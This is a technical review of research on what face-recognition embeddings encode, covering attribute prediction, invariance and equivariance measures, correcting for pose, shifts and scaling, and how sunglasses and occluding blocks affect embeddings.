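Terhörst and colleagues sorted the attributes into three classes. An attribute is "easily-predictable" if balanced accuracy exceeds 90% on all the test photographs, and "predictable" if it exceeds 90% only on the half where the predictor is most confident. The rest are "hardly-predictable".

To measure confidence, they ran the predictor 100 times on each embedding, switching off a different random half of its neurons each time. If xᵢ is the probability that run i gives to the predicted answer, the confidence is

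½ · average of xᵢ − ½ · average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is high when the runs give the answer a high probability, and the second lowers the confidence when they disagree.

Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. The total counts properties such as sex and glasses twice, because both datasets have labels for them. Each attribute's class is based on the recognition model that scored higher. On LFW, for example, the label "Black" counts as easily predictable because it reached 95.3% with FaceNet, despite reaching only 63.2% with ArcFace.

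As with decoders, a failure may be due to the predictor or its training data rather than the embedding, a point Terhörst and colleagues stress. In their results, the ArcFace predictor identified sex with 98.4% balanced accuracy on CelebA but only 83.9% on LFW. The recognition model was the same, so the lower LFW score reflects the predictor more than the embedding, because the predictor had far fewer photographs to learn from. For sunglasses, the ArcFace predictor had only 74 positive training examples and scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing, although it scored 90.0% for ordinary glasses.

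Labels can also limit a predictor's accuracy. People may disagree about which faces are oval, and no predictor can reliably reproduce inconsistent labels. Terhörst and colleagues were surprised that hairstyles, beards and accessories were easier to predict than the shape of the face, nose or mouth, which ought to matter more for recognition. This could be partly because people agree more easily on whether someone is wearing a hat than on whether they have a big nose.

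An automatic classifier had produced the LFW labels, and Terhörst and colleagues removed 51.7% of them, keeping only the clearest cases. That improved label quality but probably made the test easier. For bushy eyebrows, FaceNet scored 96.3% on LFW and 83.4% on CelebA.

A predictor can succeed by relying on correlations, just as a decoder can. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women, 80% of the women wear lipstick, and none of the men do. A predictor that answers "lipstick" for every woman is correct for everyone who wears lipstick and for about 83% of those who don't, so its balanced accuracy is about 92%. Terhörst and colleagues measured 92.8% for lipstick with FaceNet and 91.4% with ArcFace, and they note that most lipstick wearers in CelebA are women. Testing the predictor on women alone would show whether the embedding records lipstick itself.

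### Feeding the predictions back into the picture

Li and colleagues also used their predictors to correct pose, expression and lighting, which their search for a matching face often got wrong. In the original search, a separate network uses the embedding to predict a starting input code z for StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. The search then adjusts z to match the embedding alone.

The improved method adds two explicit targets. From the embedding e, the predictors estimate the landmarks l̂(e) and the colour histogram ĥ(e) of the original photograph. The search then minimises

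‖F(G(z)) − e‖² + 0.0006 ‖l(G(z)) − l̂(e)‖² + 0.01 ‖h(G(z)) − ĥ(e)‖²

where G is StyleGAN2, F is the recognition model, and l and h measure the landmarks and histogram of the generated picture. An ordinary histogram changes in jumps when pixels cross from one brightness range to the next, so it cannot guide small adjustments to z. Li and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version, in which each pixel moves gradually between ranges.

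The predictors take only the photograph's embedding as input, so the targets add no information about that particular photograph beyond its embedding. The targets amplify faint signals that would have little effect on the first term.

By eye, the changes were substantial. The landmark target mostly corrected the pose, and the histogram target brought the lighting and skin tone closer to the original. The scores, calculated from 84 photographs of 78 people, barely moved:

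| Targets in the search | Squared error | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 2.05 | 12.98 | 0.14 |
| Embedding and landmarks | 2.14 | 13.21 | 0.14 |
| Embedding, landmarks and histogram | 2.03 | 13.35 | 0.15 |

The increase in PSNR means the typical pixel error fell from about 57 to 55 on a 0–255 scale. Adding the landmark target improved PSNR but made the squared error worse. This can happen if most pictures improve slightly and a few get much worse, because averaging PSNR gives less weight to very large errors. Li and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between photographs, so changes this small could be due to chance.

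Pixel scores also measure pose poorly. If a head has the right angle but sits slightly too far left, most of its edges are in the wrong place. Running a landmark detector on the original photographs and the reconstructions would have tested the claim about pose directly.

The experiment needs another control, which would repeat the search with the average landmarks and histogram, or with predictions from somebody else's embedding. When the embedding provides little information about landmarks or colours, the predictors' outputs are close to the average. An average histogram could improve the score just by preventing unusually bright or dark pictures. The control would show how much of the improvement came from the embedding.

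Some of Li and colleagues' pictures are more informative than these scores. They reconstructed pairs of photographs of the same person that differed in lighting, expression or pose, and the reconstructions differed in the same way. Identity could not have caused these differences. However, Li and colleagues show only a few examples, and the method failed when the predicted landmarks were inaccurate. StyleGAN2 also tends to produce frontal faces, so large head turns were often smaller in the reconstructions than in the photographs.

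### Easy to predict but small in effect

A predictor can detect a property almost perfectly even when the property has only a small effect on the embedding. For example, suppose an embedding has 512 numbers, and a vector s of length 1 and random direction represents everything in a photograph except glasses. The recognition model adds 0.1w to s if the person is wearing glasses and subtracts 0.1w if not, where w is a fixed vector of length 1, and then rescales the result to length 1.

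A predictor can detect the glasses by checking whether the dot product of the embedding and w is positive. It makes a mistake only if s happens to point more than 0.1 in the opposite direction along w. The typical size of this component of s is 1/√512, or about 0.044, so the predictor is right about 99% of the time. But for two photographs that differ only in the glasses, the cosine similarity is

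(1 − 0.1²) / (1 + 0.1²) ≈ 0.98

The glasses therefore lower the similarity by only 0.02. By comparison, in the ArcFace ResNet-50 that Leroy and colleagues tested, the similarity between pairs of photographs of the same person averages 0.29 below a perfect match.

If the recognition model added or subtracted 0.5w instead, the similarity would fall to 0.60, but the predictor's accuracy would rise only from 99% to nearly 100%. Once a property is easy to predict, accuracy hardly changes even if the property's effect on the embedding becomes many times larger, so researchers have to measure distances.

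### Distances between different people

Leroy and colleagues measured how 40 attributes affect distances between people. They used about 55,000 CelebA photographs of 1,965 people and five recognition models: a FaceNet, two versions of ArcFace, an AdaFace and a SphereFaceR. For each attribute, they selected at most one photograph per person with the attribute and one without it. They then compared distances between photographs that share the attribute value with distances between those that do not.

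If glasses had no effect, the two sets of distances would have the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance measures how different the distributions are:

KS = max over d of |F_same(d) − F_different(d)|

F_same(d) is the share of pairs with the same attribute value that are at most d apart, and F_different(d) is the corresponding share for pairs with different values. KS is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

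Most attributes made a statistically significant difference, but every KS distance was well below 1, so no attribute divides the embeddings into separate clusters the way identity does. Statistical significance is a poor measure of effect size, because even a tiny difference is significant with enough pairs. The usual test also requires independent measurements, but each photograph here contributes to many pairs.

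FaceNet's KS distances were generally higher than ArcFace's. Leroy and colleagues used straight-line distance for FaceNet and cosine distance for ArcFace, but this does not make the comparison unfair, because KS depends only on how the distances rank the pairs.

They also compared each attribute's KS distance with how much the attribute varies among photographs of one person. If a person has the attribute in a share p of their photographs, its entropy is

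H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attribute's entropy for one person is 0 if the attribute never changes across that person's photographs and 1 if it appears in half of them. Leroy and colleagues averaged this entropy over all people. Across the 40 attributes, the rank correlation between average entropy and KS distance was between −0.57 and −0.66, depending on the recognition model. Attributes that stay the same for a person, such as sex, tended to affect distances more than changeable ones such as smiling.

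This is desirable in a recognition model, but entropy does not fully separate stable attributes from changeable ones, because rare attributes also have low entropy. If everyone wore a hat in 3.3% of their photographs, the entropy would be only about 0.2, even though a hat is as easy to change as an expression. The KS distances may also reflect correlated attributes. For example, bald people could have similar embeddings partly because most of them are men.

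### Changes within one person

Leroy and colleagues generated more than 120,000 pictures of 40 artificial people to study changes in photographs of the same person. They used GAN-Control, an image generator with separate controls for pose, age, hair colour, lighting and expression. They also adjusted brightness, hue and image quality directly.

A recognition model is invariant to a property if its embedding stays the same when the property changes. Leroy and colleagues define approximate invariance in terms of the average distance d̄ between photographs of the same person. A change from x to t(x) satisfies it if

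d(f(t(x)), f(x)) < δ d̄

where f is the recognition model and δ is a chosen fraction between 0 and 1. In the glasses example, the distance is 0.02. With d̄ at 0.29, the model would pass for any δ above about 0.07.

For their main comparison, however, they used a different measure, which they call invariance energy. They estimate the direction v(e) in which a small change to the property moves each embedding e, and scale it to length 1. The energy is the average, over pairs of nearby embeddings e and e′ of the same person, of

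1 − v(e) · v(e′)

The energy is 0 if changing the property always moves nearby embeddings in the same direction, and 1 if the directions are at right angles on average. The hypothesis is that a network learns to ignore a property by folding its space irregularly, like crumpling a sheet of paper, which disorders the directions. In a small test network trained to sort points using two of their six coordinates, the other four did have higher energy.

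Leroy and colleagues interpret low energy for a property as sensitivity to it. All the face models they compared had low energy for head angle and age, and high energy for low-level properties such as contrast and lighting, so by this measure the models are most sensitive to head angle and age. FaceNet had lower energy than ArcFace and AdaFace for every property, which makes it the most sensitive model by the same measure.

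But invariance energy does not measure how far the embedding moves, because it scales every movement to length 1. If changing the brightness always moved the embedding by a tiny amount in the same direction, the energy for brightness would be 0. If turning the head caused large movements in a different direction for every picture, the energy for pose would be about 1, wrongly suggesting that pose has little effect on the embedding. Low energy is closer to evidence of equivariance, meaning that the embedding changes in a regular way that can be modelled and undone. Random noise may dominate the direction of very small movements, which would help explain why high energy can still indicate real invariance.

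Leroy and colleagues tested their measure by fine-tuning ArcFace and AdaFace models on images of 10,000 artificial people, varying one property at a time. This teaches the model to give the same identity to pictures that differ in that property. For both models, the energy of each property rose most when they fine-tuned on that property. The measure therefore responds to training for invariance, which supports using it to compare one property's energy before and after training. But the test doesn't establish that a property with higher energy than another moves the embedding less.

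### When an encoded property affects matching

Li and colleagues argue that non-identity information makes two photographs of the same person look less similar than they should. This is right in principle, because cosine similarity uses every number in the embedding and no later layer can learn to ignore the ones that encode glasses. But the effect may be too small to matter. A fall of 0.02 in similarity changes the decision only for pairs that were already within 0.02 of the threshold.

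A property can also help recognition. If a man always wears glasses, an embedding that records the glasses makes his photographs easier to match to each other and harder to match to photographs of someone without glasses. The training loss can then reward the model for keeping this information, even though he could take the glasses off.

In *Understanding Deep Face Representation via Attribute Recovery*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recover attributes from embeddings in two stages. As Leroy and colleagues describe it, the method first reconstructs a face and then measures how significant each attribute is to the recognition model. The results suggest that recognition models give more weight to the jawline and the proportions of the face than to expression and head pose. This need not conflict with Terhörst and colleagues' finding that accessories are easier to predict than facial shape,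 because that finding concerns how easily a predictor reads a property, not how much the property matters to the model.

Ren and colleagues also use the recovered attributes to explain individual decisions, including mistakes, through counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the model to reach another decision, for example that it would have accepted a pair if one face had a narrower jaw. This comes closer than predictor accuracy to testing whether the model uses an attribute, because it concerns the decision itself. But the method starts from a reconstruction, so errors in the reconstructed face could carry over into the explanation. Confirming an explanation requires editing the original photograph to match it and running the recognition model again.

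*CounterFace* (2024), a dataset of artificial faces for such tests, requires each edit to look natural, preserve the person's identity, change the intended attribute, and leave all other labelled attributes unchanged. An edit that meets these conditions can still alter something unlabelled, such as skin texture. Researchers can check for this by passing a photograph through the same editing software without changing the attribute, then measuring how far the embedding moves.

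With suitable edits, researchers can easily count how often adding glasses changes a match decision. They fix the threshold, add glasses to one photograph in each same-person pair, and count the accepted pairs that the system now rejects. To test for false matches, they add the same glasses to photographs of two different people and count the rejected pairs that the system now accepts. An average change in distance, such as the one Rombach and colleagues measured for glasses, does not provide either count.

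The KS distance does not provide them either, because false matches come from the few pairs of strangers with unusually similar embeddings. Suppose the system falsely accepts 0.1% of pairs in which only one person has glasses and 1% of pairs in which both do. The second rate is ten times the first, but the difference is only 0.9 percentage points. If the gap between the cumulative distributions were no larger at any other embedding distance, the KS distance would be 0.009.

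There is evidence of such an effect for sex and race. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021) cites findings that recognition models give higher similarity scores, and significantly more false matches, to different people who share these attributes. It also cites evidence that models can recognize people from facial features unrelated to sex or race, though somewhat less accurately. Neither result comes from changing one attribute at a time, and some of the false matches may be due to other facial features that people of the same sex or race share.

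Another approach is to remove a property from the embedding and see whether matching changes. Li tried this with expression. Starting from trained recognition models, the thesis continues training with the loss

L = L_identity − 5 L_expression

where L_identity is the ArcFace loss and L_expression is the loss of a classifier that tries to identify one of seven expressions from the embedding. The minus sign rewards the recognition model for making the classifier fail, while the classifier continues to learn.

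On IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames, the true accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.1% rose from 95.55% to 97.70% for a model trained on MS1MV3, a large set of web photographs, and from 90.9% to 91.93% for one trained on VGGFace2. Li concludes that removing non-identity information improves recognition.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because the lower figures come from an earlier paper and the new models also had additional training, which alone could have improved them. Leroy and colleagues' fine-tuning instead reduced performance on the real photographs in CelebA, possibly because the training pictures were artificial.

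Li also does not report how well expression could be predicted after the training. The loss rewards confident mistakes by the classifier, so the model could lower it by making the classifier label smiling faces as angry, without removing the information about expression. A fairer test would continue training two copies of the same model, one with the expression term and one without, and then train a new expression predictor on each. If the copy trained with the expression term matched faces more accurately and its predictor did worse, expression had probably been interfering with matching.

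## Pose, position and scale

Turning the head changes which parts of the face are visible to the camera, while rotating, shifting or resizing a finished photograph changes only the face's angle, position or size in the image. Many recognition systems align each face crop before the model processes it. Alignment standardises position, size and tilt, but it cannot reveal a cheek that was hidden from the camera. The training data for a model that uses aligned crops therefore includes many turned heads but few tilted or off-centre faces.

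Three angles describe head pose. Yaw is a turn to the left or right, pitch is a nod up or down, and roll is a tilt towards one shoulder. Roll has almost the same effect on the face as rotating the picture, so alignment mostly removes it and leaves yaw and pitch.

### Head pose in the embedding

Križaj and colleagues found that Deep Face Decoder reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings keep much of the original head pose, while those from ResNet-50 embeddings largely lose it. But the ResNet-50 embeddings may still contain some pose information.

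Researchers can also look for pose in the embeddings themselves. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), cited by Križaj and colleagues, found in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* that directions in which face embeddings vary strongly are correlated with viewpoint and gender. Landmark predictors can succeed even if the property they read barely changes the embedding. This finding links viewpoint to large changes, although a correlation does not establish how much of the change comes from viewpoint.

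An embedding can encode pose even when a simple method reads it poorly. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) tested seven general-purpose image encoders, none of them a face recognition model, on videos of people moving their heads through a wide range of angles. It measured how well the embeddings ordered the frames by head pitch, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering. The average was 0.80, compared with 0.41 for a baseline without training. For DINOv2, the main method reached only 0.72 but a nonlinear one reached 0.99, so the embeddings contained nearly all the information about the order, in a form the simpler method could not fully use.

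The effect of pose on matching is harder to measure, because real photographs with different poses usually differ in other ways too. In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a generative editor to turn the heads in LFW photographs by different amounts, then tested 19 recognition models. AdaFace's accuracy fell from 99.83% to about 96.8%, but it also fell to 96.7% when the same editing method only opened people's eyes or mouths. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the editing rather than the change in pose.

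### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be a recognition model and t a change to a photograph x, such as a rotation by 30 degrees. The model is invariant to the change if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

It is equivariant if

f(t(x)) = A f(x)

where the same map A works for every photograph. Invariance is the special case in which A leaves the embedding as it is. A model can also be neither, if the rotation moves each person's embedding in a different way that no single map describes.

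Equivariance makes it possible to predict the effect of a change, but undoing the change also requires A to have an inverse. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and a change to the photograph acts on it as the matrix

A = [[0.8, 0], [0.3, 0.5]]

The embedding (1, 2) becomes (0.8, 1.3), since 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3. The inverse matrix is

A⁻¹ = [[1.25, 0], [−0.75, 2]]

and it restores the original embedding, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 and −0.75 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.3 = 2.

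If the second row of A were zero, (1, 2) and (1, 5) would both become (0.8, 0). We couldn't tell from the result which was the original, because the second number would have no effect on it.

Real embeddings can fall between these two cases. Suppose the second row is (0, 0.01), so the second number shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The exact inverse multiplies it by 100, along with any irregular variation. If the second number averages zero across faces and has a typical size of 1, and the irregular variation has a typical size of 0.01, multiplying by 50 gives the smallest squared error, but on average it recovers only half of the original value. A correction fitted to minimise squared error therefore pulls uncertain parts of the embedding towards the average face, much as a decoder does with uncertain pixels.

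Leroy and colleagues found low invariance energy for head angle, but this indicates regularity only among nearby embeddings of one person. Equivariance with a single map is a stronger condition, because the map has to work for different people and for embeddings that are far apart.

### Rotated, shifted and resized faces

Križaj and colleagues tested whether a linear map could undo three kinds of geometric change. They took photographs from VGGFace2 and computed the embedding e of each original and the embedding e′ of its changed version. For each change, they then found the matrix M that best predicts the first from the second:

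M* = argmin_M Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − M e′ᵢ‖²

This matrix corresponds to A⁻¹ in the two-number example. Križaj and colleagues fitted separate matrices for rotations in 30-degree steps, for shifts in four directions, and for scaling by 0.5 and 1.5. A matrix for VGG-16 embeddings has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million.

They gave the decoder both the changed embeddings e′ and the corrected embeddings M*e′. The uncorrected reconstructions differed by type of change:

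- **Rotation.** Beyond 30 degrees in either direction, faces were practically unrecognisable for both recognition models.
- **Shift.** Reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings were badly degraded. Those from ResNet-50 embeddings still showed reasonable faces.
- **Scale.** VGG-16 embeddings produced faces with poorly visible features and little likeness to the person. ResNet-50 embeddings preserved the likeness to some extent.

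After correction, the reconstructions were upright, centred and of normal size. Reconstructions from rotated photographs also looked reasonably similar to those from the unrotated originals. Križaj and colleagues conclude that both models are equivariant to some degree.

The decoded face's likeness to the person is stronger evidence for this conclusion than its upright pose, because M can only get that likeness from the rotated embedding. Least squares fits M to produce embeddings of upright faces, so even if rotation had erased everything about the person, M could still return something close to the average upright embedding, which the decoder would draw as an ordinary upright face.

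A stricter test of the maps would be to apply the 30-degree correction twice, which should undo a 60-degree rotation if rotation acts on the embeddings in a regular way. Križaj and colleagues fitted a separate map for each angle, so each map could work on its own even if the maps did not combine this way.

### Matching before and after correction

Križaj and colleagues measured how well identity survives when one photograph in each LFW pair is rotated by 30 degrees, shifted horizontally by 20% of the detection window's width, or halved in size. The table gives the true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

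| Change to one photograph | VGG-16 | VGG-16, corrected | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | – | 99.3% | – |
| Rotated | 62.0% | 67.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Shifted | 76.4% | 78.8% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Halved in size | 31.4% | 48.3% | 88.9% | 94.0% |

ResNet-50 is nearly invariant to the rotation and the shift, at least for matching. It loses about 10 percentage points when the face is halved in size, and the linear map recovers half of that loss. VGG-16 loses more from every change. Its map recovers most of the small loss from shifting, but only about a third of the losses from rotation and scaling.

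Križaj and colleagues fitted the maps on VGGFace2 and tested them on LFW, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorising particular people or photographs. But the smallest differences in the table, such as the 0.1-point gains for ResNet-50, mean little. LFW's standard test has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, so 0.1 percentage points is three same-person pairs. A false accept rate of 0.1% also corresponds to only three different-person pairs, which makes the threshold uncertain. The large gains for half-size faces are much more convincing.

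The losses that remain after correction may arise because the change erased information from the embedding, or because its effect is regular but not linear, in which case a more flexible map would do better. Scaling may also have removed detail from the photograph itself, because a face of half the width and height covers a quarter as many pixels. This probably isn't the main cause, since many recognition models work well with crops of 112 by 112 pixels, half the width and height of the crops here. Shrinking each photograph and enlarging it again before computing the embedding would separate the effect of lost detail from the effect of the change in size.

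### Ruined pictures from usable embeddings

VGG-16 embeddings of horizontally shifted faces must still contain a good deal of information about identity, because the shift lowers the model's true accept rate by only 2.8 percentage points, from 79.2% to 76.4%. Yet the images reconstructed from its embeddings of shifted faces look ruined, and Križaj and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 encodes identity poorly when a face is not well aligned. The two results may not cover exactly the same cases, since the reconstructions include shifts in other directions and perhaps larger ones.

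The likely explanation is that the decoder learned only from embeddings of aligned faces, so it had no chance to learn how shifting a face changes its embedding. Križaj and colleagues reject this explanation because the ResNet-50 decoders also learned from aligned faces and still produced reasonable pictures of shifted ones.

That comparison is inconclusive. If a shift barely changes ResNet-50's embeddings, as its match rates suggest, the decoder receives input similar to its training data. If the shift makes VGG-16's embeddings unlike those used in training, the same kind of decoder can fail even though the person is still identifiable from the embeddings.

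A simple case shows how an embedding can change a lot without affecting the match rate. Suppose a shift adds the same vector of length 0.5 to every embedding of length 1, at right angles to all ordinary embeddings. After rescaling to length 1, the cosine similarity between a shifted embedding and any ordinary one is

1 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

times its previous value. This applies equally to same-person and different-person pairs, so their order stays the same. The threshold for a false accept rate of 0.1% falls by the same factor, and the true accept rate does not change. The decoder, however, receives a component that it never met in training and may respond to it in any way.

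The linear correction supports this explanation. M* receives only the shifted embedding, so when it makes the reconstruction resemble the right person again, that embedding must have contained the information needed for the likeness. In the simple case, M* would only have to subtract the added vector.

A more direct test would be to train a new decoder on embeddings of shifted photographs, with the original centred photographs as targets. If the new decoder produced images of the right people, the failure would clearly be due to the first decoder.

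The same example shows that the match rates in the table can understate the effect of a shift on a system whose operators chose the threshold using well-aligned photographs. A working system usually keeps its threshold fixed. With a threshold of 0.50, a same-person pair whose similarity fell from 0.52 to 0.47 would no longer match, even if the true accept rate at a fixed false accept rate stayed the same.

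### Alignment in newer models

Not every newer model tolerates shifts as well as ResNet-50 does. In *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) trained small vision transformers on aligned faces and tested them on IJB-C twice, first with aligned photographs and then with the face detector's crop resized to 112 by 112 pixels, which simulates a failure of alignment. The plain transformer's true accept rate fell from 92.2% to 21.6%, at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

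They traced the problem to how a transformer handles position. The score for how strongly patch i of the picture should draw on patch j is

s_ij = (Q_i · K_j + B_ij) / √d

Q_i and K_j are vectors computed from patches i and j, d is their length, and B_ij is a learned adjustment for position. In an ordinary relative encoding, B_ij depends only on where the patches lie relative to each other, so it stays the same when the face moves, even though the patches now show different parts of it. Kim and colleagues made B_ij also depend on where patch i lies relative to five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.

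| Position information in the transformer | Aligned | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 21.6% |
| Distance between patches | 92.7% | 34.7% |
| Distance between patches, plus landmark coordinates | 91.0% | 14.9% |
| Patch positions relative to landmarks | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Same, with separate adjustments for each part of the network | 94.2% | 91.9% |

The improvement came from describing each patch by its place on the face; supplying the landmark coordinates alone did not help. The description stays roughly the same when the whole face moves, which builds approximate invariance into the model. Križaj and colleagues' linear maps instead correct the embedding after the model has produced it.

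The fall to 21.6% is not directly comparable with ResNet-50's results on LFW. Kim and colleagues used a different benchmark and a false accept rate ten times stricter, and a raw crop can be wrong in position, scale and tilt at once. Training may also explain part of the difference, because a model trained on loosely cropped photographs has to handle faces of varying size and position. Despite the low match rate, the embeddings may still contain the information. Fitting a linear map from the embeddings of raw crops to those of aligned crops would show how much of it a simple correction could recover.

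*SapiensID* (2025) notes that recognition models perform poorly when alignment fails, and proposes a model that doesn't need alignment. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which combines face, body shape and gait, uses Kim and colleagues' encoding to make its face model more robust to misaligned crops.

### Correcting a turned head

Undoing a head turn is harder than undoing a rotation of the picture, because the photograph lacks part of the face. Stanishev, Lu and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization*, attempt this inside the embedding. Their method builds on DREAM, short for deep residual equivariant mapping, which estimates the difference between a profile embedding and a frontal one and adds it to the profile embedding. Their version is

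e_frontal = e + T₁(e) ⊙ P₁(p) + T₂(e) ⊙ P₂(p)

Here p describes the head pose, T₁ and T₂ are small networks that compute corrections, and P₁ and P₂ turn the pose into a weight for each number in the correction. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. For a frontal face, the weights can be close to zero, which leaves the embedding almost unchanged. Unlike Križaj and colleagues' maps, this correction is nonlinear and varies with the angle of each photograph.

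With a ResNet-50 trained using ArcFace, the complete method raised accuracy slightly, from 93.37% to 93.83%, on CPLFW, a version of LFW with larger differences in pose. On CFP-FP, which compares frontal with profile photographs, accuracy rose from 98.48% to 98.67%, also a small gain. The baseline was trained on the same photographs, including the artificial profile views.

Even these gains do not isolate the effect of the correction, because Stanishev and colleagues first trained it together with the backbone. In the final stage they froze the backbone and continued to train the correction, which raised accuracy from 93.58% to 93.83% on CPLFW and from 98.60% to 98.67% on CFP-FP. CFP-FP has 7,000 pairs, so the second increase is about five pairs. There was also little room to improve, since the best of Kim and colleagues' models reaches 99.30% on CFP-FP.

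This method provides limited evidence about what the embedding records. A separate network estimates the pose p from the photograph, so the correction could work even if the head angle could not be read from the embedding. Success would show that a known head angle has a predictable effect on the embedding. Estimating p from the embedding alone would test whether the embedding contains enough information to correct the pose.

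The alternative is to turn the head in the photograph before computing the embedding. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested this with lineups from CASIA-WebFace, a set of about 490,000 photographs. For each source picture, the lineup contained another photograph of the same person and the five photographs most similar to the source. A recognition model succeeded if it ranked the right person first.

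| Processing of the lineup photographs | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| CFR-GAN, which generates a frontal face | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| NextFace, which reconstructs the face in 3D | 43.4% | 25.0% |

Both tools made recognition worse. Norman and Farid suggest that the tools remove or distort distinctive features, and they observed blurred skin textures and warped faces. A tool that generates a frontal view also has to fill in the hidden side of the face, and the recognition model then encodes the made-up details as part of the person's appearance.

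The results do not prove that correcting the embedding is better, because Stanishev and colleagues used different models and easier tests. Part of the drop may also come from Norman and Farid comparing processed pictures with an unprocessed source photograph. ArcFace's accuracy rose to 92.8% when they applied CFR-GAN and a face restoration tool to cases that a classifier selected as likely to fail without help. Applying both tools to every lineup photograph lowered it to 77.8%.

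## Occlusion, glasses and hats

Hats and sunglasses hide part of the face, as turning the head does, but they also add an object to the image. An embedding could encode the object, encode only that part of the face is missing, or encode neither. Reconstructions alone are rarely enough to tell these cases apart, because the decoder fills the covered area with something in all three.

### Natural coverings

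Križaj and colleagues examined Deep Face Decoder reconstructions of LFW photographs of partly covered faces. With VGG-16 embeddings, the covering became part of the background in two photographs, became part of the body or hair in two others, and changed the colour of the face in another two. With ResNet-50 embeddings, the reconstructions kept the informative part of the face and mostly dropped the covering. Glasses remained visible even with ArcFace training.

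Križaj and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 encodes coverings as meaningful features of the picture, while ResNet-50 discards them. But the decoder can draw hair even if the VGG-16 embedding contains no information about hair. Most objects that block a face are rare in the training photographs, so the decoder may replace them with something more common. As with pose, the ResNet-50 embeddings may also retain weak traces of the covering.

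### Blocks over the eyes and mouth

In a more controlled test, Križaj and colleagues placed uniform blocks over the eyes, the mouth or both, and decoded the resulting embeddings. For all four pairings of recognition model and perceptual network, the reconstructions showed glasses where the eyes were covered and mostly showed an open, smiling mouth where the mouth was covered. The person usually remained recognisable, attributes such as gender were preserved, and the changes stayed close to the covered area. The paper shows only a couple of faces, so it is unclear how often this happens.

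Their explanation is that the recognition model has learned a manifold, a limited range of embeddings that correspond to plausible faces. A face with a block over the eyes is not plausible, but the model maps it to the part of this range that contains faces with sunglasses. On this account, the decoder draws glasses because the embedding resembles that of someone wearing them.

Alternatively, the glasses could come from the decoder. Križaj and colleagues trained it on VGGFace2 and do not mention adding blocks to the photos, so it probably never learned to draw one. Given an unfamiliar embedding, it may draw the closest thing it did learn to draw. The four pairings agree, but this doesn't rule out the decoder as the source, because their decoders shared a design and training photos.

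For example, suppose sunglasses move a person's embedding by 0.4 in a direction w. A block moves it by 0.3 in the same direction, and by 0.6 in a perpendicular direction in which ordinary faces hardly vary. If the decoder has learned to associate w with glasses and ignores the other direction, it draws glasses for the block too. But the block and sunglasses embeddings are √(0.1² + 0.6²), or about 0.61, apart, so the recognition model separates the block from sunglasses more than it separates sunglasses from a bare face, which are only 0.4 apart.

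A test by Križaj and colleagues suggests that their decoder can ignore part of an embedding in this way. They used adversarial noise, a slight alteration to a photograph calculated to make a network give a wrong answer. They altered a photograph of one person in four ways so that a classifier would name somebody else, then decoded the embeddings of the altered versions. The classifier often recognised the original person in the reconstructions, especially those from VGG-16 embeddings, although some from ResNet-50 embeddings took on traits of the other person's gender. They conclude that the noise had little effect on the embeddings and mainly misled the classifier's final layer. However, they show only one pair of people, a ResNet-50 classifier judged the likeness, and noise aimed at the embedding itself could have a different effect. In their larger test on LFW, verification also became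 much less accurate when one photograph in each same-person pair contained noise, which is hard to explain if the embeddings had barely changed. Replacing the noisy photograph with its reconstruction restored much of the accuracy, so the decoder probably ignored much of the change and produced an ordinary face.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test whether the glasses come from the recognition model or the decoder by comparing embeddings of the same person with a block over the eyes, with real sunglasses and with neither. They would need several sunglasses photographs of each person to measure how much those embeddings normally vary. If the block embedding is about as close to the sunglasses embeddings as they are to one another, the recognition model encodes the block as it does sunglasses. If the block embedding lies well outside their range, the decoder is responsible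 for at least part of the resemblance.

The experiment also needs a control for the missing eyes. Blocks and sunglasses hide the same features, so their embeddings could be close even if the model encoded nothing about the covering. Researchers could add a bright green block of the same size. If its embedding is as close to the sunglasses embeddings as a black block's is, the closeness probably comes from the missing eyes rather than any resemblance to glasses.

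They could also train a second decoder to reproduce photographs with and without blocks, keeping the blocks in the target images. If it draws blocks as blocks and sunglasses as sunglasses, the embedding distinguishes them and the first decoder failed to use that information. An attribute predictor trained only on ordinary photographs would not show whether the embedding distinguishes them. In the example above, it could predict glasses from the movement along w, just as the first decoder draws them.

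### Real and artificial sunglasses

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) made part of this comparison in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*. They used the AR dataset, which includes photographs of 126 people smiling, with a neutral expression and in real sunglasses. They used an app to add artificial sunglasses to the neutral photographs. The embeddings of the smiling photographs were more similar to those of the photographs with artificial sunglasses than to those with real ones, perhaps because of bright reflections on the real lenses. Real and artificial sunglasses therefore may not have the same effect, although the real sunglasses photographs could also have differed in other ways. The study did not test blocks, which could be added to the same neutral photographs.

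Their main experiment used 15,088 high-quality photographs, each with and without artificial sunglasses. The two versions differed only in the area covered by the sunglasses, so pose and lighting could not explain the result. They tested two ResNet-100 models, one trained with ArcFace and one with AdaFace, by using each person's newest photograph to search a gallery of older ones.

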